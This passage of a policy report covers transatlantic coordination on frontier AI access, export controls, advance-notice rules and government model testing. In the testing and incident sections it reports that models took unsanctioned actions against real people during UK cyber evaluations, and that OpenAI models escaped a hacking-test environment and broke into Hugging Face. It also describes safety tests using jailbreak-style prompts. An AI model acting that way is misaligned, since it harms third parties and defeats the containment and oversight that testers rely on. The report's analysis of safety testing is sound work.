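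| What security is required? | Anthropic's own requirements | Identity checks and access controls, stricter for Red | Unpublished |
| What uses are allowed? | Finding and fixing software flaws | Authorised defensive work, with no access for customers | Protecting critical infrastructure |
| Is there notice before access ends? | None in June 2026 | Dated notice when OpenAI retires a model | None published |
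| Is there an appeal? | None published | None in the published rules | The order creates no enforceable rights |

Approving whole countries would be simplest for European companies and would give ministers an agreement to announce. But it would also give access to every careless firm in an approved country, increasing the risk that hostile intelligence services obtain the models, which Washington fears. EU governments also have reason for caution, because the American chip rule of January 2025 split the member states into two tiers, and a country list for models could divide them again. Approving companies one at a time is safer, but the 200 or so members of Glasswing are a tiny fraction of those that Anthropic expects to need access. Approving only agencies would be quick and would let ENISA or its British counterpart study a model, but neither can repair a bank's software for it.

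The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which the US government treats the UK and all EU members as eligible, national cyber agencies check individual companies against a common standard, and the developer makes the final decision. The US government would then have to rely on the judgement of 28 national authorities, some much stronger than others, so it would reasonably want to inspect a sample of their work.

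That common standard should guard against diversion to foreign military intelligence, the danger Lutnick cited in June. Besides password security, it would have to cover who can use the account, how long the company keeps its logs, whether contractors have access and how quickly the company reports a stolen key. Nationality is a difficult issue because European companies employ people from all over the world. However, Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted the approved organisations' foreign employees, which suggests that Washington can accept controls based on employer instead of nationality.

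Permitted uses will be easy to agree on for a company defending its own network, but harder for shared services. Many small banks leave their computer systems to an outside firm. Under Daybreak's rules, that firm could apply for access and test the systems it runs, but could not pass its access on to the banks. Government use is a harder problem because an intelligence service that uses a model to find flaws in its own ministries' software can use the same model to break into someone else's. A forum could limit its scheme to defence and leave intelligence services to make their own arrangements, as they already do.

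Advance notice of a cut-off matters most to the grid operator that still has 25 security holes to fix. Developers already give notice of ordinary changes. OpenAI, for example, has announced that an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, will leave its programming interface on 1 February 2027. A government that believes spies are using a model will not give that much notice, and a fixed 30-day warning would give those spies 30 more days of access. The notice period could instead depend on the reason for the cut-off. Officials would close a suspect account at once. If they restricted a model generally, organisations that had already passed the security checks could keep using it for a few weeks, for repairs only and with every request logged. Washington might well accept this, because it made a similar exception when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 was still blocked.

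A forum would have the least power over appeals. If OpenAI turns down the Belgian company, only OpenAI can change the decision, though governments could ask developers to give reasons and have a second person review the file. If the US government is responsible for the refusal, no European official can overrule it. The court review that the Center for American Progress wants would mostly help American developers, and a foreign customer might have no standing to ask for it. A forum could realistically obtain a written reason where secrecy allows, a named official who must reconsider the case, and a deadline for that official's reply.

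## Export rules and advance consultation

The Belgian grid operator would lose access to its model under laws that Congress wrote mainly for physical goods and technical know-how. Lawyers still dispute whether those laws cover remote use of a model, and the Commerce Department issued its June order without waiting for the dispute to be resolved. A forum cannot settle it, but could give European governments warning of the next American order, and Washington warning of European orders that hurt American companies.

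### What US export controls cover

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the president to control exports of goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security does this through regulations that treat the parts of an AI system very differently.

Chips face the strictest rules. Since October 2022 the bureau has repeatedly tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. It also uses its foreign direct product rule to claim authority over some goods made abroad with American technology or software, so a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence.

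For years, a Chinese company that could not buy such chips could rent time on them in another country. Renting out computing power generally fell outside the regulations if no controlled item moved, as the law firm Freshfields explained in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold, given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), works out at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

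A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. In January 2025, the control list gained a separate entry for unpublished weights of the largest models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule deleted it.

The bureau long treated the use of software over the internet as outside its powers if the customer received no technology or source code. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown noted were still on the bureau's website in June.

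If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, even inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and the rule is why the June letter covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

### The legal basis of the June letter

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, in the 2018 act, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and expressly allows it to do so by informing a person that a licence is required. But this power applies to technology that the government has identified through a process with public notice and comment, and models three days old cannot have been identified by name in that process. The second, in the bureau's regulations, lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach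 military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second power is suited to letters about a specific suspicious buyer. Commerce has regularly sent chip companies such letters about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but had never sent one that covered every foreigner.

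Lawyers also dispute whether using a model is an export at all. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the bureau decided in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that access does give away the technology, because rivals can train their own model on a frontier model's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay calls this argument weak because the regulations don't treat sharing machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

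*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more favorable to the government, calling its legal framework "facially plausible" the day before Bloomberg printed the letter. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that Commerce might control. Model weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mostly affect foreign employees. Some of the models' answers might also qualify if they contained information necessary to build a controlled cyber weapon. A ban on all foreign use is hardest to defend, because Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The letter named the models themselves and no particular outputs.

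Commerce's position therefore looks weak for an order as broad as June's but stronger for a narrow one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on them.

Congress may give the government more power anyway. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, and at the end of July the bill was waiting for a Senate vote. It would let the bureau control foreigners' use of restricted items over a network. Its sponsors are targeting Chinese use of American chips, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that the bill could also affect how the bureau sees its powers over AI models. European governments would be unwise to rely on American judges to prevent another suspension, especially one that ends before a hearing.

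Officials have not given up the tool either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. He said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

### European licences and Dutch machines

The EU Dual-Use Regulation applies in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences. It lists goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and a company needs a licence to send them outside the EU. Sending listed software electronically counts as an export. Unlike the American rules, the regulation mostly restricts transfers out of the EU rather than sharing with foreign nationals inside it, so a French company can usually share technology with a Chinese engineer in Lyon without an export licence.

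Member states can add their own items. According to Calcara and Meyers, the Netherlands, Spain, Germany and Lithuania have done so for technologies such as semiconductors and quantum computers. The Commission wants more coordination, arguing that outside powers can pressure member states more easily when they are divided. But some governments insist that the Commission has no role in export controls.

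The regulation contains a small consultation rule. Before a national authority licenses a sale that another member state refused in the previous three years, it must consult that state. The authority may then grant the licence anyway, but it must explain its decision. The rule gives no state a veto, and it works between governments that guard their licensing powers closely.

The Netherlands issues the most important European export licences for AI. ASML's most advanced lithography machines have never gone to China, because the Dutch government would not license them. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for some of the previous generation, and a year later it extended the requirement to two older models that the United States already controlled. The Biden administration had pushed hard for such controls, and Calcara and Meyers recount reports that it threatened to use the foreign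 direct product rule against the Netherlands. The administration also wanted controls on parts and chemicals from the German companies Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF.

Some Europeans suspected that Washington was protecting American chip-equipment makers, because those firms regularly received export licences while ASML faced strict limits. American officials could point to the growing share of ASML's revenue that came from China. Whoever was right, the dispute shows that Europeans also make decisions Washington would like to hear about early. The Dutch government itself would have to promise to give that notice.

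### Four months' warning in 2025

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. A much larger middle group faced stricter licensing and limits on quantity. Countries of concern, such as China and Russia, faced strict controls or refusal.

The 17 EU members in the middle tier were Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. The US government said the tiers reflected how well each country could prevent smuggling. Calcara and Meyers point out that Poland, Greece and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy, which made their placement hard to explain. The tiers were also hard to reconcile with the EU's single market, in which a company in Munich can normally ship a server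 to Warsaw without permission.

The Biden administration published the rule on 15 January and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Industry and allied governments protested during those four months. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, mainly because of the burden on American companies. The formal repeal came eighteen months later, with the November 2026 rule on remote access.

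Europeans had no more say over this rule than over the June order, but they had time. The new administration changed its mind before anyone in Warsaw lost any chips. Even one day's notice of the June order would have let a European company finish urgent work or move it to another model.

### CoCom, Wassenaar and speed

Western governments have coordinated export controls since the start of the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994 they used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. By the end it had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. A member generally needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc.

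The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 with more members and weaker obligations. Its participants, including Russia, each decide on their own exports. If a country approves a sale that another has refused, it should tell the others within 60 days, so the goods may arrive before the others learn of the sale. Participants can change the control lists only by consensus, normally at a meeting each December. Calcara and Meyers describe the arrangement as inactive since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

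The German Marshall Fund paper on the June suspension argues that regimes like Wassenaar are too slow for AI. That is plainly right for control lists. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Commerce restricted it three days later and lifted the restriction by the end of the month. Even without Russia, Wassenaar would not have discussed the model until December.

But CoCom also needed consensus, so consensus alone does not explain the delay. CoCom's members had a common adversary, and any one of them could block a sale, whereas any Wassenaar member can block a new control. Countries that want to move faster can also act outside Wassenaar. In 2024 the US introduced controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, and exempted countries that adopted equivalent rules.

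A transatlantic notice rule would avoid the problem of a veto, because it would require a government to tell its partners about a decision but not to get their agreement. Requiring the forum to approve American export controls would bring the veto back, and Washington would not accept that.

### Pax Silica and the November declaration

Washington has put more effort into Pax Silica than into any consultation with Brussels. According to ITIF, the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders, and lists the EU as a guest. The Dutch probably took part without signing, since Calcara and Meyers still described them in April 2026 as hesitant to join an American-led group that sidelined the EU.

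By April, Sweden and Greece had joined, but the EU had not. The Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and by August there were 25 signatories. Joining gave the EU a place in talks about minerals, energy and chips, but there is no public sign that it was also promised a warning before the next cut-off.

The US then proposed the wider economic security pact that EU countries objected to in November. One of their objections was to the term "superintelligence", and it probably stems from a change in US terminology. Under Executive Order 14434, US agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", and the November chip rule does so throughout. The EU's main law on the subject is called the AI Act, so signing a text that uses the new US term could create confusion about what the text covers.

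The signing went ahead in San Francisco on Sunday 15 November. That evening EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that nine governments had agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China. This is almost certainly the Pax Silica declaration, because the date, city and subject match. The next day Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) put the number at ten, the US and nine partners, as did Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) in December. Ten is therefore the better figure, though it is not clear who the nine partners are or whether any is an EU member state. Most of the 25 governments that had joined by August evidently did not sign.

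The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. One of the groups could take up advance notice of export controls, but a rule agreed there might leave out most of Europe.

### A notice rule

A workable consultation rule would apply when one side was about to stop organisations in the other's territory from using a frontier model. It would cover US export letters and published rules, as well as European Commission orders to restrict or withdraw an American model under the AI Act. The Netherlands could also include changes to its lithography licences, which would give Washington another reason to agree. The rule should exclude measures against a single suspicious account or named buyer, because a warning might reach the target.

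The duty to notify would begin when officials first asked a company to withdraw a model or when a draft order went for signature, whichever came first. Starting it at the first internal discussion would fail, because no administration would tell foreign governments about every argument between its agencies over export controls. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), for example, cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

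Published rules could come with 30 days' notice, and orders to a single company with 72 hours' notice. The 72 hours would give governments time to find out which hospitals and grid operators used the model and to ask for exemptions. The bureau already allows more time under some controls. Its November rule, for example, gives data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. Organisations in allied countries had less than five hours between the June letter and the cut-off, and most were not told even then.

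In an emergency, officials could act without waiting the 72 hours. A named senior official would have to state in writing what harm was likely within that time and why a narrower measure would not prevent it. The administration had tried a narrower measure a few weeks before the June order, when it asked Anthropic to cut off one global telecommunications company. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. European governments would receive emergency notice at the same time as the AI company, followed by a call within 24 hours and a written explanation within 72. The June letter had no end date, but under this rule organisations that had already passed agreed security checks would regain access for defensive work after 14 days, unless the official renewed the order for them and gave reasons.

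The White House would need to make the promise for the whole government, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not always control its own rules. When Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the weakness in Fable 5, they suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent directly, according to Herrera and Nolan. Lutnick signed the letter the next day. November's remote access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A licensing officer who had promised to warn Brussels might not have known in time to do so.

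If the rule were non-binding, no court could enforce it, so the remedy for a breach would have to be practical. A missed notice could trigger a meeting of senior officials within 48 hours and bring the 14-day exemption forward to that day. Commerce would need to write the exemption into its regulations beforehand, as it did in 2024 for countries with equivalent controls. A commerce secretary could still override it, but only openly and in writing. The injured side could also suspend its own duty to give notice, but compensation for lost business is unrealistic.

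### The June dates under the rule

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives enough detail to test this on the June order, which would surely have counted as an emergency.

| Washington time | Brussels time | What happened | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Early Friday | Amazon shared its report on Fable 5 with officials | Nothing yet |
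| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | 7 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models | Emergency notice to European contacts |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | 11:21 p.m. | The letter reached Anthropic | A copy of its terms |
| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Saturday, about 4 a.m. | Fable 5 went offline | No further step |
| Saturday 13 June, 1 p.m. | 7 p.m. | The models were offline | A call by this time |
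| Monday 15 June, 1 p.m. | 7 p.m. | Anthropic's staff met officials at Commerce that day | A written explanation by this time |
| Friday 26 June | Friday 26 June | Lutnick exempted approved US organisations from the Mythos 5 controls | Access for vetted Europeans, or a reasoned renewal |

Advance consultation would have given European governments about nine hours' warning on a Friday night. That would have been enough time to tell a bank's security team to save its work, and for the British testers who knew Fable 5's safeguards to call the Commerce Department before Lutnick signed the order. It probably would not have changed the order. Downing Street asked the White House for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Consultation would have helped more on 26 June,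 when Washington restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations while European ones had to keep waiting.

The warning might have come even earlier. A US official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5, but someone at the company said the demand came at 1 p.m. If the official is right, the duty to notify would have begun that morning.

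### Leaks and delay

American officials have good reasons to dislike such a rule. Every extra person who knows about a coming cut-off might warn the company, its investors or a hostile intelligence service, which could then use the model as heavily as possible until access ended. European governments might also use the notice period to lobby. And if officials believe that someone is about to misuse a model, even a few hours of diplomacy could be too long a delay.

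The emergency exception solves most of the delay problem, because officials can act at once and call allies while the company carries out the order. In June, officials had time to call allies. A senior White House official told Politico, in remarks quoted by the privacy association IAPP, that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before it turned to export controls.

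Leaks are harder to rule out. To limit the risk, the notice could go to one contact in the Commission and one in the UK, and to a national government only if the order affected it in some special way. It would give the model's name and the cut-off time but not the evidence, and the contacts would pass it on to users only after the company had received its order. The added risk would have been small in June, when Amazon and at least five other companies had already been calling senior officials about the model. It would be greater if only the government knew about the danger. In that case, Washington could reasonably wait until the model was offline before telling anyone abroad.

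## Shared testing of models

The British testers who could have telephoned the Commerce Department on 12 June knew Fable 5's safeguards because Anthropic had invited them to try to break those safeguards. Most government testing of frontier models depends on such invitations, and in September 2026 the White House showed how quickly one can lapse. European and American testers already exchange methods and have run some tests together, so testing would be an easy subject for a forum to begin with. They are much further from accepting each other's results.

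### How a government test works

Before testing begins, a developer and a testing body agree on which models the testers will see and on what terms. CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They build on earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI may test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

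The UK AI Security Institute also relies on companies' consent. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they were working voluntarily with both the British and American institutes to strengthen their safeguards.

A thorough test requires two versions of the model. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it shows how well the safeguards hold, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none.

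For hacking abilities, testers often use a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with no deliberate way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models found a way in after testers switched off their cyber safeguards. In August the institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, and that it had changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Governments that test together would need to agree who is responsible when models take such actions.

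Finally, the testers write up their findings, and someone decides who may read them. At CAISI, experts from other agencies can join an evaluation and comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work takes place in classified facilities. The public sees much less. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* also reports some officials' view that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The pause probably helps explain why, at the end of June, the public had only Anthropic's account of what CAISI thought of Fable 5's safeguards.

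The UK institute publishes more. In April it reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. Afterwards the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

The EU's position is different because the AI Office has legal powers to test models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not establish whether it complies, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can require access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint outside experts. But the act covers models on the EU market, so the AI Office probably could not use this power to obtain a model before its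 release. To get earlier access, it would need a voluntary agreement like the British one, which a developer could decline. The office can also hire testers. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for work worth about €9 million to help assess dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems.

### How the UK institute lost its access

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had not done this before, and that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic had announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

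The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released on 22 September. President Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the UN in New York that day.

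A senior US official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". That order of access fits Executive Order 14409, which puts the US government first, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* pointed out in the summer. The claim that this was already the practice with every model is harder to accept, because the UK institute had tested Fable 5 in the weeks before its June launch. The official may have meant that American testers finished first on that occasion.

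On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give the UK institute early access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the newspaper's explanation that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes, and names Google DeepMind as a third company affected. The Telegraph's report is the only source for the reversal. Reuters asked Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic about it and received no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Zero Energy results of 1 December suggest that the institute and OpenAI are working closely again, though it is unclear whether the testers had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

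In April 2024 the UK AI Security Institute announced that it had signed an agreement with its US counterpart, now CAISI, to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. But the request to withhold models came from the White House, and an agreement between two testing bodies gives little protection against a more powerful office in one of their governments. The developers also had strong reason to comply with the request after the June suspension.

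Informality did have one advantage for London. A minister with good connections in Washington could restore access without anyone having to amend a regulation or win a court case, and the episode lasted about five weeks. A smaller country or an EU agency might have waited much longer.

A forum could ask the White House for a rule that US testers receive a new model first and British and EU testers receive it by a fixed day within the American review period. If US officials needed longer to protect their own systems, they would tell the allied testers and give a new date. This would respect the reason the senior official gave. Developers could write the same date into their access agreements. The White House could still break the rule, but the British would know on that day that something had changed, instead of learning it from a company's product announcement.

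### What three joint exercises found

European and American testing bodies also meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a November 2026 study by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, found three published joint tests.

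| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and the UK | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, the UK for hacking |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each part |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks only |
| Subject | School maths, reading and general knowledge | Whether models refuse harmful requests | Whether models with tools act harmfully, and how well they hack |
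| US part | Joint leader | Not among the listed participants | None |

The testers knew that the pilot's tests were old and easy. They wanted to see whether three institutes would get the same score from the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that at first they did not. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore measured 89.9 percent and the US 96.4. The teams exchanged code and reviewed the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the software that extracted the model's final answer and to limits on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, with the UK at 94.8.

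The reading test produced a larger gap, which came from the teams' choice of instructions rather than a mistake. The US team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The US team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving the instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. Each approach is defensible, depending on whether the tester wants to know what a model can do at its best or what an ordinary user will get. But if a law had set a threshold of 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the US team's test.

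For the language exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Protections against trickery were the weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili and some other languages, a model would sometimes give a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Another AI model graded the answers, and native speakers checked its work. Vij and colleagues thought people were still necessary for judging answers that mixed warnings with harmful content. Most results come from a single run in each language, so the small differences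 deserve caution.

The exercise on agents, models that can use tools and act on their own, was the largest. Its part on fraud and data leaks used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The agents behaved safely in about 40 percent of the English tasks, and the better of the two agents reached at most 57 percent in any language. The best scores in the earlier exercise, where the models only had to talk, were around 99 percent, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. The two automated graders disagreed with human graders on 23 and 28 percent of the tasks, so their grades again needed checking.

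In the hacking part, the UK, Australia and the AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks, ten times each, and then changed one setting at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that the choice of task set mattered most and were somewhat surprised by how little most other changes mattered. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), brought almost no extra successes. More randomness in the answers hurt one model's performance but did not affect the other's.

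This is more encouraging for shared testing than the pilot was, but testers still could not have predicted which settings would matter. A stronger model might make good use of the extra text that these two used poorly. The simulated computers also had faults in 13 to 40 percent of the failed tasks, so the scores may understate the models' hacking ability.

The work was unevenly divided. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. As far as the published reports show, neither Kenya, which wrote new fraud tasks in 2025, nor Canada ever ran a model, so the division did not simply follow national wealth. The AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. A transatlantic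 forum would benefit from adopting this recommendation, because if the AI Office only ran British and American tests, it would learn a lot about hacking and much less about any danger that worried Europeans more.

The US role has shrunk since the pilot, but the other institutes still use American methods. In the 2025 hacking tests, they used CAISI's version of one of the two task sets. None of the three reports describes a test of an unreleased model, so the network has not yet tried the kind of work that was at stake in June and September.

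### Methods, results and joint tests

Governments can cooperate on testing models in four ways, each requiring more trust than the one before. They can exchange methods, share results, test a model together, or accept a partner's result instead of running their own test.

Exchanging methods is the least demanding form of shared testing because it needs neither a model nor a developer's permission. The network finished its first guide to good practice around the time of its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide covers choosing tests, making scores comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs, and it builds on earlier guidance from NIST, CAISI's parent body. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises an essay in which the Canadian institute argues that testers should be open about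 a test's purpose and method but withhold the actual questions about biological or cyber weapons. Published questions could help attackers, and could also end up in the next model's training data and spoil the test.

Results are harder to share because they are partly the developer's secrets. A tester at the UK AI Security Institute who found a flaw in Fable 5's filters could describe it to the AI Office only if the institute's terms with Anthropic allowed it. A forum could draft a standard clause for access agreements, letting a testing body pass its findings to named counterparts unless the developer objected to a particular detail. The UK would be a natural place to start because, according to the institute, it signed a joint statement on advanced AI with Germany on 30 June and an agreement with the Australian institute a month earlier. In the US, CAISI would need permission from officials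 who had stopped it from publishing. It also changed leadership in the spring, when Chris Fall became director after a predecessor from Anthropic was reportedly pushed out within four days.

Joint tests of an unreleased model need the developer and both governments to agree at the same time. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests, conducted before release, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. There is no public sign that the AI Office has taken part in anything similar. It could reasonably ask to observe the next joint test, which would let the Americans see how it handles secrets before they share more.

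### Accepting each other's results

Governments usually accept each other's test results through a mutual recognition agreement. Each side keeps its own rules but lets the other side's laboratories check products against them. Under the agreement the EU and the US signed in 1998, a laboratory in Germany can certify that a router meets American radio rules, and one in Ohio can certify that it meets European rules. Each government vouches for its own laboratories and can challenge the other's. The manufacturer saves the cost of a second round of tests abroad. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has long been the agency that approves American laboratories for this work.

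The 1998 agreement covered six kinds of product, with mixed results. Recognition became routine for telecommunications equipment. It never worked properly for electrical safety, largely because the US workplace safety regulator kept its own procedure for approving laboratories. The part on medical devices also failed. The part on medicines, under which each side accepts the other's factory inspections, stalled for well over a decade. It did not fully take effect for human medicines until 2019, after the two sides rewrote it and the US Food and Drug Administration assessed the inspectors of all 28 countries then in the EU. The UK now has a separate agreement with the US that covers some of the same products.

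The cybersecurity agreement that Washington and Brussels promised in their 2025 trade framework would presumably apply the same idea to the security of connected devices and software. Even there, the two sides' rules are badly matched. Makers of most connected products will have to meet the security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027, while the comparable American label is voluntary. Certifying that a router has no default password also would not measure an AI model's ability to break into it.

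Frontier models are harder to test across borders than routers. The laboratory in Germany can test routers for the American market because it can read the American rule. The American tests for covered frontier models are classified, so a European laboratory could not apply them, and European officials could not judge what an American result meant. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a partial solution. US export rules for encryption long stated publicly how strong a product could be before it needed a licence, while the government's methods for assessing it stayed secret. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keep the detailed tests classified. European testers could then at least look for the same dangers with their own tests.

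Even if Washington published everything, unsettled testing methods would be a problem. Scores from three friendly institutes can differ by more than nine points on a reading test, so no regulator can safely treat another's score as its own. Models also change faster than routers. Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 between June and July, so a certificate for the June version would have been out of date within three weeks. At present there is no certificate to recognise, because neither CAISI nor the UK institute formally passes or fails a model.

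The history of the medicines agreement suggests starting with the testers. CAISI, the UK institute and the AI Office could each run the same unclassified tests on an open model, then compare logs as the pilot teams did. They could repeat this every year until they understood the remaining differences. The AI Office could then accept a CAISI or British result as evidence about the same version of a model, while drawing its own conclusion and keeping the right to test again. Developers would less often have to hand over versions without safeguards, which are dangerous if they leak. Washington could leave out its classified tests, provided the Europeans treated anything covered only by those tests as untested.

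## Reporting and responding to incidents

Testing a model can cause an incident. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. European governments had good reason to want an early warning, because Hugging Face has users worldwide and nobody knew at first where else the models had been. Several laws require developers to report such incidents, but only to the authorities that supervise them. None requires an American authority to warn a European one, or vice versa.

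### Who must report what

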